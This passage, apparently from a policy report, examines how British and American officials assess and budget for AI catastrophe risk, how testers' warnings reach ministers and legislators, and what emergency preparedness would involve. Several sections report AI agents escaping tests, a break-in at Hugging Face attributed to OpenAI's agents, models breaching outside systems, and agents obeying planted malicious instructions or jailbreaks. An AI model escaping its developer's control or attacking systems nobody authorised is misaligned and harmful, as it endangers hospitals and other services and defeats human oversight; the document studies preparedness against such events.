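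The approach fails when the response depends on the cause. If hundreds of agents attacked many hospitals at once, someone would have to work out which model the agents were using, who was running it and who could switch it off, and a plan for storms would not help with that. An acute entry would give the problem a scenario, an owner and a list of the capabilities needed to respond. The AI entry in the *Chronic Risks Analysis* has "example mitigations", which the government warns may not represent its current policy. The technology department's register may well contain better plans, but local emergency planners work from the national assessment, and Jarvis did not suggest that they receive the department's register.

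A second written question was about how the government coordinates its preparations for loss of control. The reply in *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026) was mostly about research. AISI was studying whether models could evade human control and how inclined they were to act against their instructions. It was also helping to fund work on making models behave as intended. This research could reduce the danger and supply the missing judgement about intent, but Narayan named no body or process that coordinates preparedness. By October he was promising to make Britain better prepared for serious incidents with autonomous AI, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

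### What the critics wanted, and what changed

AI first appeared in the register in 2023. Tech Monitor's *AI, cybersecurity and drone attack threats pinpointed* (2023) reports that Darren Jones, then an opposition MP, objected that AI was "barely mentioned" and that ministers didn't know what to do about it. Three years later, Jones presented the new edition to Parliament as Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister, with AI still listed as a chronic risk. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, welcomed the 2023 edition's recognition that AI risks were both chronic and acute, but found them missing from the acute entries, even though AI could make accidents and cyberattacks worse. The government has since partly fixed this for cyberattacks.

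Others objected to the method. In 2021 a House of Lords committee on risk assessment criticised the government for secrecy, for not looking far enough ahead and for neglecting unlikely disasters with very large consequences. The Royal Academy of Engineering, which reviewed the method for the government, wanted officials to consider several scenarios for each risk and to pay more attention to how one failure sets off others. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, two New Zealand researchers, argued that national risk assessments hide value judgements in technical choices, such as how many years to cover, and tend to leave out global catastrophes.

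Covid-19 showed the danger of planning for a single scenario. Before 2023, British planners prepared for a pandemic resembling influenza and assumed the same plan would largely work for other respiratory diseases. According to the 2025 register, officials now assess impacts using varied scenarios, alongside the outside challenge and rolling updates. The *Chronic Risks Analysis* is partly a response to the complaint about short horizons, and its advice to planners covers the next 20 years and beyond.

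These reforms help less with AI than with most risks, because one document describes long-term risks and a separate one, covering a shorter period, assigns the scores. A danger that might become severe in eight years therefore gets no score. Officials have a decent reason to keep the scoring period short for attacks, since hostile groups change their plans quickly.

Averaging different scenarios is another weakness. ITPro reports that in 2023 officials gave all cyberattacks one average position on the grid, with a likelihood of 5–25% and a moderate impact. That may describe cyberattacks fairly as a group, but an average can hide the one scenario that would justify most of the spending.

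### The first American assessment

*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), the RAND study of AI and five other threats, concluded that the risk of a global catastrophe had grown in recent years and would probably keep growing over the next decade. Supervolcanoes and asteroids did not contribute to the increase.

The researchers drew on existing studies and did not test any models themselves. They treated AI largely as an amplifier that could make a pandemic or a nuclear war more likely or more damaging. They also considered more direct harms, in which AI destabilises governments and economies or people lose power to it. They described these dangers in words, without giving probabilities. The Act allowed this because it calls for separate estimates of individual threats only where feasible and credible. In 2024, nobody had data on AI comparable to geologists'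 dates for old eruptions or astronomers' counts of asteroids.

Calling AI an amplifier is reasonable, but it also affects budgets, much as in the British register. If AI makes an engineered pandemic more likely, the assessment records the increase under pandemics, and the natural response is to give health agencies more money for vaccines. Those vaccines would be useful however the pathogen arose, but the assessment then gives less support for spending on AI itself, for instance on testing whether models help people make pathogens.

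The RAND study is now mainly of historical interest, because it was finished almost two years before the break-in at Hugging Face. Later official work addresses loss of control more clearly. According to a summary by ASIS International, a security professionals' association, the 2026 international report treats it as a hypothesised malfunction that may be very costly or impossible to reverse. The House of Lords Library tells peers that experts have found theoretical routes to loss of control, but that its likelihood and impact are uncertain. In July 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, from the Singapore AI Safety Institute, listed loss-of-control risk assessment as a separate research priority, so researchers are still learning how to produce the number that officials are asking for.

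One way to estimate the likelihood of an AI catastrophe that has never happened is to break it into steps. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) argues that most discussion of AI catastrophe is vague, with few step-by-step accounts of how today's systems could come to threaten humanity. If assessors can write out the steps, they can estimate the probability of each and multiply them. For example, a model might have to be able to break into critical networks, try to do so unprompted, escape its developer's controls, and get past the networks' defenders.

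This makes the argument easier to follow but doesn't necessarily settle it, because mild disagreements about each step can multiply into a large one about the total. If two experts agree on those four steps, but one thinks each is 1.8 times as likely as the other does, one expert's total will be about 10.5 times the other's. The steps also affect each other. A model good enough to get past a hospital's defenders may be good enough to escape its developer, so assessors who treat the steps as independent can end up with a total that is far too low.

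### What a budget office can do with a tenfold range

Suppose, for illustration, that an AI catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and that its probability is between 0.1% and 1% a year. A budget analyst would multiply the two to get an expected loss of between $1 billion and $10 billion a year. A measure that cuts the risk by 5% would then be worth between $50 million and $500 million a year.

On the British grid, with its five-year period for accidents, this tenfold difference would move the risk from a likelihood score of 2 to a 3. That looks like a detail. To a budget office it could decide whether the programme exists, although only for programmes within a certain range of cost:

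| Yearly cost of the measure | Net result if the probability is 0.1% | Net result if the probability is 1% | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 million | Gain of $20 million | Gain of $470 million | Buy it |
| $200 million | Loss of $150 million | Gain of $300 million | Depends on the probability |
| $800 million | Loss of $750 million | Loss of $300 million | Reject it, on these figures |

The analyst can decide on the first or the last of these without knowing the probability. The $200 million measure breaks even at a probability of 0.4% a year, so the experts need only say whether they think the true figure is above or below that. They may still disagree, but about something that affects the decision.

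The other inputs are also guesses. The 5% reduction may be the weakest of them, because nobody has watched a safeguard prevent an AI catastrophe. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, asked 24 American experts which measures were most promising for reducing the probability of one. They used a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's views. Such a panel can probably rank measures better than it can judge whether one of them cuts the risk by 5% or 2%. If the reduction is 2%, the measure is worth $20 million or $200 million a year. Combining the two uncertainties gives a value between $20 million and $500 million, a 25-fold range.

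An expected loss also averages over very different years. In this example, the government loses nothing in almost every year and $1 trillion in one terrible year. The UK government's *The value of resilience* models a smaller version of this for cyberattacks on financial firms. In many years a firm may lose nothing significant, but a one-in-100 loss exceeds £230 million for a mid-sized firm and approaches £466 million for a large one. A government that could not comfortably absorb the terrible year has reason to pay more for protection than its expected loss, as householders do when they buy fire insurance. The objection is that the same argument applies to pandemics, nuclear war and large asteroids, and a treasury can't pay extra for protection against every catastrophe that someone can describe.

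### When to buy information first

Better information is worth paying for when it could change the decision. It couldn't change the decision on the $30 million measure, so another study of the probability would waste money or serve as an excuse for delay.

A study of the risk could change the decision on the $200 million measure. Suppose the budget office thinks 0.1% and 1% are equally likely to be right. The measure is then worth $275 million a year on average, for an expected net gain of $75 million. If a study could reveal the true figure, the office would buy the measure only if that figure was 1%. It would gain $300 million half the time and nothing the other half, or $150 million on average. The study would therefore add $75 million for each year that the office could act on it.

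The study might take a year, and the disaster could happen in that time. Ignoring discounting and the cost of the study, the office expects to gain $750 million over ten years if it buys the measure and never studies the risk. If it waits for the study before deciding, it expects to gain $1.35 billion over the remaining nine years. It expects to gain the most, $1.425 billion, if it buys the measure and starts the study immediately, then cancels the measure if the probability turns out to be low. Waiting for the study is therefore the better choice mainly when the purchase is hard to undo, such as a building, rather than a contract for emergency staff that an agency can end after a year.

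The calculation overstates the study's value, because no real study will reveal the true probability of an AI catastrophe. Analysts can find out what happens to patients when a hospital loses its network and whether its backups work, but they are much less likely to find out within a budget cycle whether some future model will try to escape its developer. Answering the first kind of question can still change a score. In 2026 British officials raised the impact rating for a water supply failure to catastrophic, because further analysis showed much larger effects on essential services than they had expected.

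A record of near misses may be a better use of money than another panel of experts. Each time an agent escapes a test or attacks a system that nobody told it to attack, assessors learn something about two of the four steps in the chain above. The Hugging Face break-in was one such case, and ITPro reports that Anthropic's models breached outside systems too. The British government said in October that it would look at how organisations could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, pointed out that a reporting duty was still under consideration and might apply only to operators of essential services that suffer an incident. In that case, officials would hear from a hospital after a break-in, but not from a developer whose agent had tried and failed to escape a test.

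## How findings reach legislators and agencies

Once officials have an estimate, someone still has to give it to a person who can act on it. Suppose AISI's testers find that a new model can get past the defences of a typical hospital network. They could publish a report with a graph of the results. Or they could write to the health secretary, say that criminals will more likely than not have this ability within a year, and ask for a decision by 1 March on whether to buy offline backups for every hospital. The letter uses the same evidence as the report, but it is a warning that someone can act on because it has a named recipient, a stated confidence, a requested decision and a deadline.

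When a warning names its recipient, that person can't assume a colleague is dealing with the problem. Stating the testers' confidence lets the health secretary weigh the warning against others, and lets auditors check years later whether the testers were any good. The warning should also include a specific request, such as buying the backups, because a minister can "note" a graph indefinitely but may have to defend a refusal to buy them. The date it sets should fall before the department sends its bid to the Treasury, or the warning will wait for the next round of bids.

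Testers are often reluctant to recommend action. AISI's first Frontier AI Trends Report, a public summary of two years of tests, was "not intended to make policy recommendations", according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. American intelligence analysts also refrain from recommending policy. Such reports only describe findings unless a minister or an adviser adds a request for action.

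### Why good warnings fail

In *Warnings* (2017), Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism chief, and R. P. Eddy describe experts who foresaw disasters, such as the flooding of New Orleans in Hurricane Katrina, but could not get officials to act. Anyone who warns of an AI catastrophe will face one of the obstacles they identify, "initial occurrence syndrome", the habit of dismissing a danger because nothing like it has happened before.

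Warnings can seem clearer after a disaster than they were at the time. Officials who ignored a correct prediction had probably also heard several about disasters that never came. Christoph Meyer, who studies warnings of war, was puzzled by claims that governments had completely ignored plentiful, timely and high-quality warnings, according to King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded*. He wondered whether researchers had exaggerated the quality of the warnings and underestimated how hard it is for leaders to decide whom to believe.

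Researchers call the gap between warning and action the "warning-response problem". *Recasting the Warning-Response Problem* (Meyer, Otto and colleagues, 2010) treats it as a matter of persuasion, and *A Theory of Conflict Warning as Persuasion in Foreign Policy* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2019) develops the idea. On this view, a warning can fail because officials don't notice it, don't believe it, or believe it but don't act. The remedy depends on the failure, since more publicity may help with a warning that nobody has noticed but won't do much for one that a minister has read and rejected.

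Faculti's *Warning about War*, a summary of the resulting book, lists three of the influences on whether a warning persuades: the nature of the conflict, the political context, and the relationship between the source and the recipient. The research can't show how often warnings about AI succeed, because it concerns wars, and governments have seen many of those. But AISI's origins fit the point about relationships. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to a 2023 Downing Street meeting between Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of progress had surprised even them.

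### Six channels

| Channel | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Classified briefing | Detail about weak points, adversaries and unreleased models | Most legislators and outside experts, and any use in a public budget debate |
| Public register | A wide audience, including local planners | A particular person who must act |
| Open hearing | Answers on the record and a chance to press for better ones | Secret detail, and often focus |
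| Letter to a head of government | A reader who can make someone responsible the same day | Any effect, if the leader is busy or unconvinced |
| Ministerial statement | A public commitment from someone with authority | Control over how the finding is worded |
| Reporting order from appropriators | An audience that controls money, and a deadline | Speed, because the order normally waits for the bill |

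Officials can send one finding through several channels. Wired-Gov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that, after AISI analysed what Anthropic's Mythos and similar models could do to computer networks, the British government wrote an open letter to business leaders about the threat. Writing to them was sensible because companies run many of the networks that criminals might attack, but the letter would not have helped a public hospital that needed money for backups.

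Officials are more likely to read findings they asked for. On 28 January 2026 the Chancellor and other ministers wrote to the Bank of England about AI-driven innovation. Breeden and Woods (2026) replied for the Bank nine weeks later in *The Bank and the PRA's response to HMT, DSIT and DBT*. Legislators can also request information. After the Hugging Face break-in, a committee wrote to the British government to ask which reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments from developers were still sufficient. UK Parliament published the letter, so anyone can check whether the reply answers its questions.

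Ministers often change a finding when they announce it. When CAISI evaluated three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025, it found that agents built on the most secure of them were 12 times as likely as leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick summed up the results as proof that "American AI dominates". A legislator who read only his remarks would not learn that the American models also answered 8% of overtly malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used. DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94%, which supports Lutnick's comparison, but 8% could be enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

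### The letter to the Prime Minister

Andy Burnham, who became Prime Minister in July 2026, spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on Saturday 28 November. AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent him a four-page letter dated the next day. On Monday 30 November he read parts of it to the Liaison Committee, which brings together the chairs of the House of Commons' specialist committees. His office published the letter that afternoon.

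Prime Minister Andy Burnham read MPs a passage from De Zoete and Burnikell's (2026) *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. In the passage, quoted in LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules*, the directors said they believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that present safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

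They reasoned from how AI companies now work. According to Inc. Russia's account of the letter, Claude did most of the work on 26% of Anthropic's research tasks in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher was directing agents that did almost six eight-hour workdays' worth of work each day, up from about half a workday at the start of the year. If agents write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check them. A mistake those systems miss could then affect the next model.

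Governments may also learn of risks late, because companies increasingly use their most powerful models internally for months before release and may never release some of them. According to the letter described in UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, which relays a Politico report, signs that AI has begun to improve itself without people may appear only after the process has started.

The directors acknowledged weak points in this argument. They had found no case of a company fully automating the development of a new model. A shortage of chips or training data could slow progress, as could the models' difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results. Many of the figures came from the developers' own measurements. A sceptic might add that Anthropic and OpenAI have commercial reasons to make their models look productive.

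The warning went to the best possible recipient, and the letter clearly stated how confident its claims were. But "highly uncertain" does little to help the Treasury choose between programmes. Press accounts of the letter mention no request for money and no deadline for ministers to make decisions. The nearest deadline was the one AISI set itself, to propose voluntary industry standards within weeks.

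Burnham responded by announcing a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. This gives the problem a senior owner, but the committee will also work on unlocking AI's opportunities and could easily spend most of its time on them. The same announcement, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, mentions £500 million for testing models, cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. That money comes from the Budget, which the government had already presented, so it was not a response to the letter.

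The letter's contribution to the committee is also hard to judge. The week before, an attack had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline, and Burnham told MPs that its speed and nature pointed to AI tools. He said organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. These events gave him reason to act even without the letter.

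The AI Security Institute (AISI) had covered similar ground publicly in May, when Keir Starmer was still Prime Minister, in a report on whether AI systems would become harder to oversee. The evidence had grown stronger since then. The institute's trends report had found that the length of some cyber tasks AI could complete unaided was doubling every eight months, and by February the doubling time was under five months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Burnham had also replaced Starmer. He admitted that colleagues "had to" persuade him to give the AI minister a seat in the Cabinet, and he credited that minister, Kanishka Narayan, with greatly improving everyone's understanding within a few months.

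AISI already had a private route to Downing Street. The government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025) announced that the institute's chief technology officer would divide her time between AISI and Number 10 and report directly to the Prime Minister. Someone in that role can explain a test result informally before anyone writes a letter. If Meyer and colleagues are right that the relationship between source and recipient is important, this access may have mattered more than anything in the four pages.

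### The testers who stopped publishing

In June 2026, by contrast, Trump administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out a new executive order. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, describes the order as a victory for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who wanted security to count for more in testing. Some officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

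There is a reasonable case for holding back some of these reports, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into networks could tell criminals which model to use and how to prompt it. This risk would justify removing the dangerous details, or delaying publication until network owners had made repairs. It is a weaker reason for withholding the reports altogether, particularly for models that anyone can already download and test.

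The centre continued to test models and work with other agencies, so the administration kept access to the findings, but Congress and outside researchers lost it. According to the Associated Press, members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, and the centre was still not publishing its research in November. CAISI gets about $10 million a year, and without public reports its supporters in Congress have less to show colleagues who ask what the money buys.

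By then, officials had also asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the news agency. This informality gives particular reason for concern to the critics who fear that political staff could alter or soften the findings. Without a written rule on who may edit an assessment, outsiders would struggle to find out whether anyone had. If the White House also controls publication, it could receive an unwelcome result and disagree with it without the public knowing about either.

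Those who favour closer ties between CAISI and the White House can point to the decision on Mythos and Fable, where Transformer found that CAISI's tests had little influence. A tester who can speak directly to White House staff might have more influence next time. That access could also help CAISI get a larger sum into the President's budget request, though Congress would then have less public evidence than before with which to judge it.

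Britain's experience suggests that testers can work closely with a leader and still publish. AISI continued to publish while one of its senior staff worked in Downing Street. But no statute guarantees that freedom. Burnham chose to release the November letter, and a Prime Minister who found the next one embarrassing might keep it private.

### A briefing in 180 days

On 16 November 2026, Senate appropriators released their draft funding bill for the Treasury and several other agencies. In the accompanying statement, they expressed concern that AI models could threaten the financial system by exploiting "zero-day" vulnerabilities (flaws still unknown to the software's makers) at banks and other institutions. MeriTalk reports that they directed the Treasury to brief them on the risks and its efforts to reduce them within 180 days of the bill becoming law.

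Analysts normally have to find someone with money who will listen, but here the people with the money are asking for the analysis. They worded the Treasury order fairly strongly, whereas in the same statement they only "encouraged" another agency to brief them about its cloud-security programme. Like most instructions in committee reports, the order is not law, but the department will probably follow it.

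The briefing may come too late to inform the next budget request or House bill. If the bill became law on 11 December, when the current continuing resolution runs out, the briefing would be due on 9 June 2027, four months after the President's request for fiscal 2028. House appropriators approved their version of this year's bill on 22 April, so on the same timetable they would approve next year's before the briefing deadline. The Senate committee, which did not release its bill until November, would have plenty of time to use the briefing. The Treasury could brief both committees early, and on this subject it probably should.

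The order requires the Treasury to give a briefing on risks and current efforts, but there is no sign that the Treasury must also estimate what better protection would cost or ask for a decision. Officials may give the briefing in private and leave no document for other legislators to read. The Senate committee could have the Treasury publish a version that omits the vulnerabilities, at very little cost. In Britain, the Bank of England drew attention to the risks from frontier models the week before Burnham's hearing.

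The draft bill would hold the Treasury's main cybersecurity account at $59 million, the same as in fiscal 2026. This doesn't prove that the senators' concern is insincere, since the account supports the department's own cybersecurity strategy, banks pay for most of their own defences, and it is sensible to ask what is wrong before buying a solution. But until the briefing leads to a change in a later bill, the appropriators will have funded only some officials' time.

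### Does secrecy or publicity move more money?

The argument for secrecy is strongest where a few people control the budget and trust the source. They can hear in private which hospital system is vulnerable, which foreign group is trying to break in and what an unreleased model can do. Congress has funded classified intelligence programmes for decades on evidence that most voters never see. Secrecy can also protect access, because developers hand over their models voluntarily and might stop if they expected every embarrassing result to appear in the newspapers. In September, LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'* relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. Nobody has shown that publication was the reason, and the British government said that Anthropic and AISI were still working together, but the episode shows how much testers depend on companies'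 goodwill.

Publishing findings gives evidence to people who would otherwise have none. AISI and others already publish a good deal, so the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and many allied organisations overstated the problem when they claimed in a letter to Senate leaders that neither the public nor lawmakers have "any meaningful insight" into what the models can do (ARI, 2026). But a member of Congress who wants more money for CAISI has to persuade colleagues on several committees, and a classified briefing that most of them never attended is little help. A published finding also lets journalists and opponents ask a year later what the government did about it.

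Publicity has a poor record of producing quick action in Washington. On 12 September, the head of Anthropic publicly called for AI companies to slow down and accept outside checks, and the head of OpenAI quickly agreed. Eleven weeks later, when both renewed their warnings, Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reported no new laws and no real enforcement. Part of the trouble may be that the warnings come from AI companies. David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's science council, dismissed Anthropic's plan as "regulatory capture", an attempt to obtain rules that large companies can afford and start-ups can't. One could equally argue that the warning is more credible because a company seldom asks a government to take the power to stop its products.

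Eleven weeks is also a very short time for Congress to act. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* reports that growing public concern and large Democratic gains in the midterm elections had made safety legislation more likely. A fair test of publicity's effect would have to run at least until the next set of appropriations.

The three cases suggest that the better channel depends on who controls the money. In Britain, a private warning can achieve a lot once it convinces the Prime Minister and the Treasury, and publishing it afterwards makes a promise harder to abandon. In the United States, hundreds of legislators share the decision, so secrecy keeps the evidence from most of the people who would have to vote for the programme. Halting CAISI's reports may therefore have hurt its budget more than similar silence would hurt AISI's. This conclusion is tentative because it rests on one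 year's events. Neither government would have to publish everything, since testers can release their judgement and their confidence in it while keeping the attack methods for a classified annex.

On 19 November 2026, 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Its founders cited the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents at Anthropic as evidence that Congress needs to understand the risks better. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports that they plan to have developers, independent experts and government officials brief members, and to respond quickly after security incidents. They also want to support members who don't sit on the relevant committees.

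A caucus is an informal group that cannot appropriate money or compel anyone to testify, so its influence will depend on what its members do elsewhere in Congress. It will also have to decide whom to believe, because the developers know most about their unreleased models but also have the most to gain or lose from the laws that follow. If the White House lets CAISI's staff speak to the caucus, they could check the companies' claims for it.

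## What preparedness for an AI emergency consists of

Legislators who believe a warning about AI still need specific measures to vote for. Preparedness has four parts: noticing that something is wrong, deciding what to do, responding, and recovering. If AI agents attacked a group of hospitals, officials would have to notice the attack and identify the model behind it. They would then have to decide who could order its developer to switch it off, and keep patients alive without the network. Afterwards they would have to rebuild the computers and find out what had happened.

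| Part | What a government buys | One thing that exists | One thing that is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing | Model tests, monitoring, incident reports | AISI and CAISI test some models before release | A national duty on developers, in either country, to report near misses |
| Deciding | Named leads, legal powers, plans agreed beforehand | A British Cabinet committee on AI, which the Prime Minister chairs | A published threshold for ordering a developer to shut down a model |
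| Responding | Containment, technical teams, continuity of essential services | Rehearsed British plans for a cyberattack on a department | A public programme of regular drills in which officials and developers practise stopping an agent together |
| Recovering | Clean backups, replacement equipment, investigations | Reports by OpenAI and METR on the Hugging Face break-in | A public investigator with a right to see the developer's records |

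Tests before release help officials prepare, but officials need other ways to detect an attack that is under way. After Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in, OpenAI took four days to find that its own agents had probably carried it out. If a hospital were attacked, officials who waited for the developer to come forward might not know for days which company to call. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would solve part of this problem. According to ITPro, it would require essential services such as health, energy and water to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The rules would also cover data centres and outsourced IT providers, but ITPro does not list AI developers among those covered.

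Britain has gained several named leads since July. Verdantix's *Andy Burnham Has Centralized AI Policy Within His Office* (2026), a consultancy's blog post, reports that Burnham broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology when he brought Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, into the Cabinet. Patrick Vallance, a former science minister, now chairs an AI Taskforce that reports to the Prime Minister and has taken over AISI. With the new Cabinet committee, there are three places where someone could be in charge, and a hospital that loses its network overnight needs to know which one to call. A Politico journalist quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* called Narayan the government's "highest-profile (only?) AI-understander". If that is even half true, the emergency plan needs to name a deputy for him.

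Leads also need powers. Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* quotes a September 2025 report by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which found that the British government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis". Ministers can make temporary regulations in an emergency under the Civil Contingencies Act, but lawyers might still be drafting a shutdown order while the attack spread. Suppose that agents start in one hospital network and the number of networks they control doubles every hour. They would control eight networks if the developer stopped them after three hours, but 64 if officials spent another three hours establishing who may give the order.

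### Two American plans and what became of them

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, groups most of this work into three capacities: detecting and understanding new risks ("situational awareness"), changing the rules quickly when a threat changes ("policy agility"), and containing the damage ("incident response"). Recovery has no separate heading. The report puts post-incident reviews under incident response, and its main recommendations don't cover rebuilding.

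CNAS was trying to persuade an administration that dislikes regulation. It argues that government preparedness also benefits the AI industry, because a disaster could set the industry back for decades, as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did for nuclear power. Its best idea may be for officials to plan compulsory testing and information sharing now, and use the plan only if voluntary agreements fail. This would cost little and impose nothing on companies in the meantime. But Congress would probably still have to pass the rules, and having a draft ready would save some weeks of writing without making them easier to pass.

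CNAS wanted CAISI to lead on AI risks across the government, but Trump assigned coordination to the Super Intelligence Force. CNAS also wanted regular reports to Congress, while the force reports to the President.

In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) considered three scenarios: an AI system escapes human control, a foreign actor steals a powerful model, and users bypass a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. For each, they asked how the federal government would find out, what it could do, and where it would fall short. They made ten recommendations, six of which are fairly easy to compare with later events.

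| Proposal in 2024 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A hotline staffed by AI security experts | Partly under way: the Pentagon's technology chief is building a system for laboratories to report breaches |
| Government auditors or inspectors inside AI companies | A weaker version: companies have agreed to hire external auditors |
| A permanent AI emergency unit | Partly: the Super Intelligence Force coordinates, but its leaders all run other bodies |
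| Plans for specific AI scenarios, with triggers | None public; US law requires a general annex on catastrophes |
| Regular drills | US law requires one national exercise, with no fixed date |
| A clear division of duties between agencies | Unsettled in the dispute over Mythos and Fable; the force might settle it |

Most of the progress came in the autumn of 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, and little of it is binding. The proposal on inspectors has been weakened the most. Wasil and colleagues had in mind the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants, who work on site but answer to the regulator. An auditor hired by the company may be just as competent, but has less reason to contact the government first.

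The paper also recommends protecting model weights, the numbers a developer produces by training a model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. If thieves have a copy, the developer cannot shut it down by switching off its own version. The same is true of models that companies release for anyone to download, so even a well-drafted power to order shutdowns would not stop many possible attackers.

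### Britain's plans don't connect

The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?*, published on 16 November 2026, found dozens of committees, strategies and frameworks with "resilience" in their titles, most of them unconnected to each other. The committee judged Britain underprepared and said the government appeared complacent. It complained that existing plans each address a single emergency, such as a power cut or a cyberattack, when several may happen at once or one may trigger another.

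AI strengthens this complaint because someone running hundreds of agents could attack hospitals, water companies and telephone networks on the same night. A hospital's plan for losing its computers may assume that the phones and taps still work. The committee's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the report, calls on ministers to set up backup communications and test them regularly.

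The committee also wants a Cabinet minister responsible only for resilience, a yearly statement to Parliament by the Prime Minister, and a legal duty on companies and public bodies to run routine stress tests. The tests would probably help hospitals most, because managers would learn before an attack whether their wards can work offline. Another minister might help less in an AI emergency, since the AI minister, the taskforce and the Cabinet committee could all still claim to be in charge. IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Warns UK Is Underprepared for Cyber Attacks* reports that the committee asked for a national strategy within six months. The Cabinet Office replied that it would "carefully review" the report, according to LondonLovesBusiness' *Lords warn 'government appears complacent' over national security*.

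The cyber bill has been in development for more than five years, but the committee also thought it still fell short of the security standards the country needs (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*). Members wanted wider regulation and regulators with enough resources to enforce it.

The committee worries mainly about hostile states. On AI, its summary cites the head of MI5, who has said that AI is "supercharging" risks from cyberattacks to biological weapons. The report is therefore good evidence about the condition of British services and supply chains, but much weaker evidence about whether Britain could handle an AI model acting on its own.

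The Cabinet Office is updating the "War Books", its classified plans for national emergencies, for the first time since 2004, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Warns AI Could Target Water Supplies and Police Systems*. In 2027, ministers and hundreds of officials will spend several days on an exercise called Albiston Shadow, responding to simulated cyberattacks and other threats to national security. Outsiders can't check whether the new War Books cover a model that escapes control, and the published descriptions of the exercise don't mention one. The organisers could easily add this scenario by telling ministers halfway through that the attacker seems to be an AI agent with no human directing it, then observing whom the ministers call.

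The exercise could also test how far hospitals can count on the armed forces. LondonLovesBusiness' *‘The civilian authorities will have to support the military’* reports that Paddy McGuinness, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Lords committee that present arrangements largely assume the military helps civilians. In a major conflict, he said, civilians would have to help the military. A hospital whose plan relies on army technicians might then find them busy, as American law directs its own planners to assume.

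Planners can use five scenarios for 2030 that the Government Office for Science wrote, which are intended to support "more robust" policy (Aldane, 2026, *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*). The UK government's *AI 2030 Scenarios*, which is not a statement of policy, sorts them by whether AI progress slows, continues or takes off. In the mildest, "Slow Burn", security measures contain most harms. Officials could test each proposed purchase against all five scenarios and start with the purchases that look worthwhile even in Slow Burn. Ministers also have a list from outside government, *Five ways the government needs to be ready for AI disruption* (2026), which the Institute for Government, a think tank, published in December.

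### A cyberattack that uses AI

The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions on 27 November tested Britain's existing plans. The government says that regular welfare and pension payments continued while some online services were offline. Burnham told MPs that "a well-rehearsed plan was then put into action", according to Vanguard's *World at AI 'tipping point', UK PM warns* (2026), though he was describing his own government's performance. If payments did go out on time, the most important part of the plan worked. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that investigators had not established who was responsible for the attack.

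A plan for responding to a cyberattack depends very little on whether the attacker used AI. Officials disconnect the affected systems, keep the essential service going by another route, and restore the systems once they know they are clean. AI changes how fast attacks move and how many can happen at once. A technical team that can help three hospitals at a time would leave 27 waiting if 30 called on the same day. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has told the country to prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical national infrastructure within two years, The Straits Times reports. Preparing for that requires a fairly ordinary budget request, for faster versions of Britain's present plans and more people to carry them out.

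Households can do some of this too. Narayan advised people to open a second bank account in case an attack disabled their first, according to The Week. A second account helps if attackers hit one bank, but not if they hit a payment network that both banks use.

### A model that nobody controls

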